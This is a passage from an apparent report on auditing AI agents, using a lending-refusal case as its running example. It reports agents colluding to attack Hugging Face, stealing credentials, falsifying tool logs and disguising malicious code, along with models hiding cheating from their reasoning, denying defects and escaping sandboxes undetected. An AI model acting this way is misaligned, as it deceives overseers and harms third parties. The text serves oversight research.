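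Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. The bank built the lending agent and uses it under its own name, so it is probably the provider of the high-risk system as well as its deployer. It would have to keep the credit query, the tool call and the letter. But the bank doesn't control the model provider's record of which model answered and what hidden instructions the serving software added. If the instruction about employment gaps caused the refusal, the most important record could fall outside both duties.

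A log can also meet the apparent requirements without recording how people and the system worked together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that lists of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people share with AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor human oversight. For example, if a loan officer approves 200 refusals in an hour, an ordinary log shows 200 human approvals but not whether the officer read any of the files.

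Companies already sell products meant to satisfy these articles. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's product, which hashes an agent's records and matches them to the Act's requirements. The hashes can reveal whether a record was changed, but not whether it contains the events that Article 12 covers.

FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, has also begun to address agents. Rhodes and Kang write that its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025, was the first to discuss supervision, recordkeeping, testing and monitoring for systems that carry out several steps on their own. They connect this to brokers' existing recordkeeping rules, and cite a legal analysis according to which regulators are shifting their attention from what an AI system writes to what it does.

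### What METR could reconstruct at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can use detailed records to reconstruct how AI agents worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators identified the agent that started the board and another that gave out hundreds of assignments, and traced how work passed between agents.

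They did this by matching the messages on the board to the tool calls in the agents' transcripts that had written and read them. To measure what was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, METR estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it could see only a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. An auditor at the bank could do the same by picking 100 refusal letters at random and looking for the tool call that produced each one.

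Some gaps came from the way OpenAI stored and selected the records. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to over-represent agents that had taken part. It later added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the board. METR significantly revised its report as it received more data.

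Agents caused other problems by falsifying tool calls, so that the record showed one command while another ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would not have helped, because these entries were false from the start. The remedy is for software that the agent can't reach to write the log.

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts to manipulate tool records that it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR states that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts it received. These statements are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but neither published account explains the discrepancy.

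The message board's contents were also in doubt, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed anything important, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the contents to an outside party each night, the investigators could have checked whether they had been altered.

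The material was also hard to review because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. One of them missed a large amount of data. Another didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

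### Warnings that OpenAI had before the attack

OpenAI had some of the important evidence well before outsiders arrived. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. According to OpenAI, staff traced it to agents in the same cybersecurity benchmark and saw that they were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, a second alert led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July.

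OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, about a monitor it expanded after the incident. The June alert suggests that detection alone might not have been enough, since staff had already looked at the activity and let it continue.

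Neither OpenAI's logs nor Hugging Face's had shown both ends of the attack, and the companies connected their investigations by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in on its systems, and its records also contained the address of an OpenAI system.

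### Privacy and data minimisation

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute also exposes private details about the people in it. The bank's log would hold an applicant's debts and income, and perhaps a letter about a sick parent that explains a gap in employment. EU data-protection law requires companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. Critics can fairly say that detailed logging creates a second store of sensitive information, which thieves may target, for use in disputes that mostly never arise.

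A company may be able to record less and still have useful evidence. Nian and colleagues suggest that it record only the fields its policies require, and redact or encrypt sensitive content. Zhu and Wang designed records that contain categories, reason codes and hashes but leave out source documents, customer records and the model's reasoning.

A company can also keep personal data outside the hash chain. The entries in *Proof of Execution* contain a hash of an action's inputs, so the company can store the inputs separately. The bank could then delete the credit report without breaking the chain. It would need to add a random value before hashing short items such as a three-digit credit score, because otherwise anyone could hash all thousand possibilities and find the match.

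A hash can confirm that a copy of the credit report is genuine, but it doesn't contain the report. If both the bank and the bureau have deleted the report, an auditor can establish that it existed but not what was in it, and nobody can replay the decision with the original input. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

Much of the conflict is therefore about how long to keep records. Six months may be too short, since Anthropic discovered its fourth incident more than six months after it happened. A bank could keep the chain of hashes for years, and the underlying documents for as long as an applicant can bring a complaint. This would limit how much personal data the bank holds while preserving the evidence long enough for someone to ask for it.

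### Why an action log seldom shows the reason

Even a complete log with an outside anchor would not show why the agent refused the loan. The agent could have made the same tool calls for any of the possible reasons, because the model computed the refusal during the forward passes between two log entries.

A log shows the reason for a decision when ordinary code makes it. If the bank's software automatically declines every applicant with a score below 500, an entry recording that this rule applied explains the refusal. Logs can also rule reasons out. If the agent declined the loan at 14:02 and the credit report arrived at 14:03, nothing in the report can have caused the refusal.

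Checking the agent's claims against the server's facts narrows the possibilities a little further. An agent that cites debts the applicant doesn't have will fail the check, but one that cites real debts will pass even if the employment gap led to the refusal.

The Hugging Face investigations faced the same difficulty. METR concluded, partly from the agents' messages and written reasoning, that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. OpenAI describes them as trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. The two accounts largely agree on what the agents did, and those actions are compatible with either motive.

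## Written reasoning and how far it serves as a record

Investigators who want to know why an agent acted usually read its written reasoning, as METR did at OpenAI. Whether they should believe it depends on why the model wrote it.

### The argument for relying on it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations, sets out the argument. It has three premises:

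1. Hard tasks need more sequential work than a model can do in its activations alone.
2. The model must therefore write some of that work down.
3. People can read what it writes, and training has not shaped the text to please them.

The first two premises depend on the bottleneck in standard models, where only written tokens can carry results from the top layers back to the bottom ones.

The third premise has two parts. The first is that a model learns language from human writing and tends to use words in its reasoning the way people do. It could in principle give them private meanings, but so far it mostly doesn't. The second part concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If developers score only the final answer, the reasoning can contain whatever helps to reach it, including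 an intention that would lower the model's score if it appeared in the answer. The bank's refusal letter is different because the bank writes it for the applicant to read.

Experience gives the argument some support. Models that exploited a flaw in a test, or obeyed a malicious instruction on a web page, have often written openly about doing so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

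The paper's claim is still modest, because even on a hard task a model has to write out only some of its reasoning, and the incriminating part might be missing. It is also unclear whether the worst harms require hard reasoning. The paper therefore separates *necessity*, where a model must write out its reasoning to do the task, from *propensity*, where it writes out reasoning by habit but could have managed without writing it. Monitors can use both, but the habit may disappear when training or circumstances change.

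This distinction is discouraging for the bank, because the argument from necessity applies to tasks that take a lot of planning, such as breaking into another company's systems, and turning down an €8,000 loan isn't one of them. A model can weigh an employment gap or a postcode in a few forward passes, and whether it mentions either one depends only on habit.

### Whether the text mentions what mattered

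Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the model reports it. In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers confirmed that the models had used the hints, then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned them.

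Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For prompts like the one about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that included it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to report more in it. Faithfulness rose at first, by 63% on one test and 41% on another in relative terms, but levelled off at 28% and 20%.

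In another experiment, models were rewarded during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a justification for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, the hint points to fish as the answer to a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, and the model writes a long argument for fish.

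Nobody has measured how often the bank's agent mentions employment gaps when they decide a refusal. If it did so at Claude's 2025 rate, and gaps had decided 100 refusals, its written reasoning would mention them in about 25. An auditor who searched the files for employment gaps would find only those refusals and could easily assume there were no others.

The experiment makes written reasoning look like a less reliable record than it would be in some real cases. Using a hint takes almost no work, so the models had no need to write about it. Anthropic acknowledges that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it is really doing.

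Newer results vary widely by model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

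The top figure may not reflect progress since 2025, because acknowledgment rates depend on how the cases are scored. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Rates also vary with the kind of influence. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that played on their tendency to agree with people. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model with one kind of influence applies to a lending agent.

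Young also searched for keywords that indicate a model acknowledged a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword counts are crude, but the gap is large enough that overseers who see only the answer probably miss most of the acknowledgments.

### Problems that a model can solve without writing

The argument from necessity depends on how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down, which researchers can measure. In May 2026, UK AISI drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight of AI might deteriorate. Its follow-up, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor and colleagues adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

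The researchers gave models maths problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem's difficulty by the time a strong student in maths competitions would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best model in earlier tests reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and Astra itself needs far less time to solve them.

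A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. It gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. One of its methods gave 9.2 minutes, probably an underestimate because it left out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered. The analysis still found a marked increase over earlier models, though the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

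This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. Models still need to write out their reasoning on long enough problems, but they can now handle longer ones without it, so tasks that once required written reasoning may no longer do so. The loan decision probably never required it, but the attack on Hugging Face, which went on for days, was far too long to carry out without it.

How far the finding extends beyond maths is uncertain. A maths problem comes with everything needed to solve it, while an agent breaking into a system has to act, read the result and think again. Each round of thinking may be short enough to leave no text, even in a long operation, though the log would still include the tool calls.

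### What makes models harder to monitor

*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It is hard to measure directly because nobody can count the misbehaviour that monitors miss in real use. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI therefore measured two proxies: a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and *controllability*, its ability to control what appears in its reasoning text.

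OpenAI compared the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data that other models had generated. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain these predictions are. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

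The result about perplexity matters most for the future, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are harder to monitor, and asks all leading developers to publish the figures for their own models, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, developers will make models harder to monitor just by improving them. This fits with OpenAI's statement to Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that the company did not intend this.

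OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. They measure what models can do, but an overseer also needs to know what models do in practice, and there is less evidence of that. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, just as a person who can do a sum in their head may write it down. A model that can keep a word out of its reasoning when told to may never do so unasked.

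### Control over the text

Written reasoning would be a poor record of how a model reached its answer if the model could adjust the text to suit whoever might read it. In March 2026, models seemed far from able to do this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented a test with over 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many produced reasoning that mentioned the violation but continued to break the instruction.

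Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer had less, and one small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. Telling models that they were being monitored raised the scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for now. But it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it acknowledged that the tests used harmless instructions as a stand-in for situations where a model has something to hide.

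Later findings are less reassuring. In tests in December, UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though 凤凰网科技 reports that they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote that Astra "has greater control over what appears in that reasoning", according to The Stack, a technology news site.

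OpenAI's view of reinforcement learning has also shifted. In March, more of this training was associated with lower controllability, while the November study found that it can increase controllability. Both results can be true, since the March result came from a single small model trained on maths. An overseer therefore can't infer a model's controllability from how much reinforcement learning it has had, and has to test the model.

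Low scores may never have been universal, either. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released because OpenAI's test did not exist yet.

All these tests gave the models explicit instructions, and UK AISI has published no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to. So the third premise may still describe how models normally behave, but it is now a weaker basis for claims about what they can't do.

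### Leaving the text alone in training

Developers can also make written reasoning a less reliable record. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating on a task, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without mentioning it.

In the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, in which the reasoning text had affected the model's reward. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, so anyone who judged the run by its text would have thought that the model was improving. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating at roughly the same rate throughout.

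This is the main reason for the common advice not to train against text that monitors read. OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, but training can still affect that reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. If human raters see the reasoning, their preferences can also influence later training.

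The position paper also recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning becomes less readable partway through training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version. The paper acknowledges that an absolute rule against training on the reasoning would exclude some forms of training that might make models substantially safer.

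Showing the reasoning to everyone would let users report problems they noticed, but it would also give companies legal and reputational reasons to make the text look safe. The paper makes no recommendation either way. Regulators and courts could create the same incentive. If a bank's model provider expects to pay damages for an embarrassing sentence in a transcript, its easiest response is to train the model not to write such sentences. Overseers are more likely to keep the text useful if they penalise harmful conduct and its concealment rather than the wording.

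### Training for informative reasoning without a monitor

Anwar and colleagues propose an extra training stage that rewards informative reasoning but involves no monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. They start from the idea that useful reasoning should make the output easier to predict. For example, if the text before a refusal would have fitted an approval equally well, a reader learns nothing from it about the decision.

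For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. The software then computes how probable each output is after its own reasoning, and how probable it is on average across all the reasoning texts in the group:

reward = [log P(output after its own reasoning) − log (average P(output) after each reasoning text)] ÷ number of tokens in the output

Suppose the model works through the €8,000 application four times, and one attempt ends with the single token "decline". That token has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning from its own attempt, and 0.3 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average of the four probabilities is 0.45, and 0.9 is twice that, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If "decline" had been equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward would have been zero.

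Two further rules limit side effects. The software caps the reward for texts that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. It also penalises the model if a given text leads to different outputs than it did before, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words private meanings.

The researchers tried this on models whose reasoning had become less informative, including a small coding model that cheated on its tests and a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects.

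| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding | Cheating that a monitor caught from the reasoning | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding | Other programs that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | Defects that the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials that a monitor caught from the reasoning | 39.5% | 93.1% |

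Longer reasoning does not explain the improvement in the coding model. When the researchers simply rewarded length, the resulting model's reasoning was about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

A third model had learned to keep its reasoning short, which saves money. On science questions, this had lowered its monitorability only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, according to scores assigned by another AI model. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings.

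These results are encouraging, but some of the improvement is in the models' behavior. The coding model did better mainly because it switched to reasoning that leads to correct programs, which is welcome but different from disclosing the incorrect ones. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

Reasoning can also predict an output without stating its cause. A refusal is almost certain to follow the sentence "the debts are too high, so I will decline", even if the applicant's postcode caused it. Anwar and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much the outcome changed. The reasoning had gained influence over the output in the coding and customer-support models, but not on the three safety benchmarks they used. They have not yet shown whether the gains survive further training, nor have they extended the method to multi-step agents.

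*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three ways of teaching models to describe how a change in the prompt affected them. One uses other models as monitors and bases the reward on their judgements of the reasoning and the answer. All three methods generally improved scores across several monitors. Google's experience is a reason to be careful with the method that rewards the reasoning directly, since the text can look better while the model's conduct gets worse.

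### What the text can support in a safety claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, and it has relied on written reasoning for much of its monitoring. In its internal work with Astra and similar models, OpenAI monitors every transcript in full, including the reasoning.

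Incriminating text is stronger evidence of misconduct than clean text is of safety. If an agent writes that it is about to use stolen credentials, an overseer has good grounds to stop it, even if the text is incomplete. Text that excuses an action needs independent support, as Mythos 5's statements about its simulated surroundings showed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that finding nothing suspicious is not strong evidence of safety when a task does not require a model to write out its reasoning.

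Written reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour can be stronger evidence when the task is long. Suppose a developer claims that its agent could not plan a week-long intrusion without leaving readable signs. The developer would have to measure how hard a problem the model can solve without writing, and how well it controls its reasoning over texts of the relevant length. It would also have to disclose whether training had rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and show that its monitor catches planted examples of misbehaviour. If the hardest problem the model can solve without writing takes a strong student 40 minutes, the claim about a week of planning has some margin, but a similar claim about a half-hour task would have none.

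Such a claim also has to be established again for each new model. A safety case that assumed a 6-minute limit would have been wrong for Astra, though reasonable for the models UK AISI had tested before it.

Logs of actions can't fully replace written reasoning for overseers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and UK AISI's December tests suggest that monitoring actions alone is becoming less reliable. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in simulated sandboxes where the monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, the model escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused the task in 64% of runs, so undetected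 escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

For the declined loan, written reasoning can support only a narrow claim. If the text mentions the employment gap, the bank has a reason to examine the instruction about gaps and rerun the application without the gap. But the bank can't claim that the applicant's address played no part just because the text never mentions it. To test that, the bank would have to change the address and run the application again.

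## The provider's serving layer

The bank can change the applicant's address and run the application again, but it can't remove the hidden instruction about employment gaps, because the provider's software adds it after the request leaves the bank. This software also does several other things that can affect the answer. It is ordinary code that engineers can read, and it is opaque to the bank only because the provider holds it.

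### What can change an answer between request and reply

Some changes happen before the model runs. The router may send a request to a cheaper model when demand is high, and the software may change the hidden instructions, reduce the amount of reasoning or cut the earlier part of a long conversation. Sometimes the software returns a stored reply to a similar earlier request without running a model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists all of these as money-saving measures that customers can hardly detect from the text they receive.

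Providers also save memory by storing a model's weights at *reduced precision*, rounding each one to fewer digits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits. The rounded model usually performs about as well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark in its original form and 77.8% at 8 bits. Such averages can hide changes in borderline cases, where the small differences introduced by rounding can turn an approval into a refusal.

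The software can also compress the model's memory of the conversation by rounding the stored states of earlier tokens or discarding some of them. If it discarded the states for the line in the credit file showing that a debt was repaid, the model might make its decision as if the debt were still open.

The provider can steer the model's activations, for instance to make it more cautious. Just before picking a token, the software can also raise or lower the scores the model gave particular tokens. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its probability relative to every other token by about 2.7. If "decline" and "approve" each had a probability of 50%, adding 1 to the score for "decline" would raise its probability to 73%. The model would have finished its written reasoning by then, so a refusal could follow reasoning that argued for approval.

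Filters check the finished text, and sometimes the request, and may block or change it. Ansari found that the big providers filter in different ways. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, OpenAI offers a separate classifier for customers to call, Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. A customer can keep a record of the settings it chose, but not of a filter that works entirely on the provider's side.

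Finally, the software controls how much of the reasoning is returned. According to Ansari, OpenAI returns only summaries, Google's programming interface returns a signature without the text, and Anthropic lets callers choose between the full text, a summary and a signature alone. A summary can omit an important sentence even if the original reasoning was faithful.

These changes differ in how likely they are to leave a clue in the text. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, notes that a hidden instruction can leak if a user gets the model to repeat it, and that retrieved documents may show up in the reply. Steering and adjusted token scores add no text to the model's input, so there is no added text to leak. For those, an investigator needs the provider's configuration records or some other access to its systems.

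### The same answer from different causes

Camargo uses the term *inference attribution problem* for the difficulty of working out, from a system's outputs alone, which part of the system caused them. The paper includes a short proof that this is sometimes impossible.

Suppose that one model, left alone, would decline this application 40% of the time and approve it 60% of the time. The provider wants refusals 80% of the time. It can get exactly this result by multiplying the probability of "decline" by 2 and that of "approve" by one third, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2. In general, the provider adds this amount to each token's score:

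adjustment = log (probability the provider wants ÷ probability the model gives)

The provider can produce any set of probabilities this way, as long as the unadjusted model gives each desired token a nonzero probability. Suppose another provider's model declines the application 80% of the time without adjustment. The bank would see the same pattern of answers from both providers, and more runs would not help it determine which one had adjusted the scores.

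The proof covers only a single input. To imitate another model on every input, the adjustments would have to vary with the input in as much detail as the other model's answers do, and few providers would have a reason to build that. An auditor can therefore often judge some causes more likely than others. If refusals double overnight while the model's name stays the same, the provider has probably changed something, but the auditor would need the provider's records to find out whether it changed the weights, the instructions or the router.

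Camargo therefore separates detecting a bias from identifying its cause. For example, an auditor who suspects that an assistant secretly promotes one brand can ask it many times to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and see whether it favours A regardless of the order. A consistent preference would be good evidence of bias, but it could come from the training data as easily as from a paid adjustment to the token scores. The paper is conceptual, and Camargo has no evidence that major providers secretly steer answers for political or commercial ends.

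In the loan case, the bank learned from its replays that the employment gap affects the result. The hidden instruction would explain this, but so would a cheaper model that had learned from its training data to treat people with gaps as riskier. The bank can't tell which explanation is right, because all its runs go through the same serving layer.

The provider could separate them easily, by running the same application 100 times in each of four configurations. The results might look like this:

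| Refusals in 100 runs | With the hidden instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | 95 | 14 |
| More expensive model | 92 | 11 |

With these invented numbers, the instruction accounts for most of the refusals and the choice of model for very few. Anyone with access to the serving layer and a record of that day's configuration could run the experiment without new science or a way to read activations.

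### Testing for a substituted model

Customers without that access can still test whether they are getting the model they pay for, but simple tests tend to fail. Asking a model for its name usually reveals its family, but not its size or precision, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name. Earlier researchers trained classifiers to tell different models apart by their writing, with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to tell original models from reduced-precision copies, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

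Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with sampling set to always pick the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. The probabilities a model assigns to tokens are more informative, but they vary somewhat with hardware and software, and many providers don't disclose them.

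A dishonest provider could also try to evade the test by substituting the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, or by learning to recognise audit queries and sending them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the second risk for tests built on unusual prompts.

Honest providers cause trouble of a different kind, because they choose their own sampling settings and hidden instructions, and these also change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test designed to tolerate this:

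1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the service and collects the replies.
2. The auditor's own copy of the advertised model computes how surprising each reply is.
3. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, until the replies as a group look about as surprising as they should. Honest differences in settings mostly affect all replies together, so this step removes much of their influence.
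4. The auditor counts the replies that are still far too surprising, by more than three standard deviations.
5. If there are more of these than honest configurations normally produce, the auditor flags the service.

On 26 services that the researchers judged honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tried. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. But in one setting, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer. There, the test never detected the substitute when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

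This test would be of little use to the bank, because it requires a copy of the advertised model and the provider doesn't publish its weights. Even an auditor with a copy would learn only how the service behaves across 200 requests. The result might show that the provider sometimes uses a cheaper model, but not that a cheaper model handled application 5521.

### Auditing hidden token counts

Customers pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read, and the sums can be large. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 model used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that providers could inflate such bills by overstating the token count or padding the reasoning, and that services built on agents could do the same with the number of calls.

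Sun and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't reveal the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token and block into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It hashes the embeddings for each token, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it gives to the auditor. In the sample response with 1,024 reasoning tokens, this takes ten rounds of pairing.

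The customer then picks tokens at random. For each one, the provider supplies the embeddings and the ten neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final hash. If the result matches the hash the auditor already holds, the token was in the set the provider committed to. To expose padding, a small classifier also checks whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. In tests, the audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

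*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) takes a simpler approach and predicts from the prompt and answer how long the reasoning should have been. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues show in *Token Inflation* (2026) that such audits check only whether the provider's reports are consistent, because the provider supplies the evidence. They recommend attestation, cryptographic proofs or having a third party rerun the computation.

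An accurate count would make little difference to the applicant. It could show that the model reasoned before refusing the loan, but not whether that reasoning mentioned the employment gap.

### A signed log of configuration changes

A provider could record its configuration separately from its customers' requests. Each time it changed a hidden instruction, filter, steering setting or routing rule, its software would add a signed log entry with the time and a hash of the new version. Camargo proposes such a log, designed so that later tampering would be detectable.

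Suppose an entry from 3 March records that version 8 of the instructions for lending customers took effect at 09:30 and that its hash is 4d1a. The bank's agent declined the loan at 14:02 that day, and the next change came a week later. An investigator can ask the provider for version 8, hash the text and check that the result is 4d1a. If the text contains the instruction about employment gaps, the investigator knows it was in the official configuration when the agent declined the loan.

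The log would be small, because one entry can cover millions of requests. It would contain no applicant's data, so the privacy objections to detailed action logs hardly apply. The provider would have to keep every old version of the text and add an entry for each request showing which model the router chose.

The log's weakness is that the provider writes it. An outside anchor would stop the provider from rewriting old entries, but the provider could still log version 8 and run something else. To rule that out, an overseer needs evidence that the logged software is what actually ran.

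### Attestation from a sealed environment

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a computer, protected by its hardware. The machine's operator can run programs in it but shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. It can produce an attestation in four steps:

1. The provider loads its serving program and the model's weights into the sealed environment.
2. The hardware or trusted start-up software computes hashes of what the provider loaded.
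3. The hardware signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. An overseer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the versions it expects.

Camargo writes the signed statement as a formula:

R = Sign_K (H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here θ stands for the weights, I for the inference policy (rules for steering, token scores and filtering), S for the sampler's settings and C for the serving code. H is a hash function, K is the signing key and t is the time. If the provider changes θ, I, S or C, the hash of that component changes, so the statement won't match the expected one.

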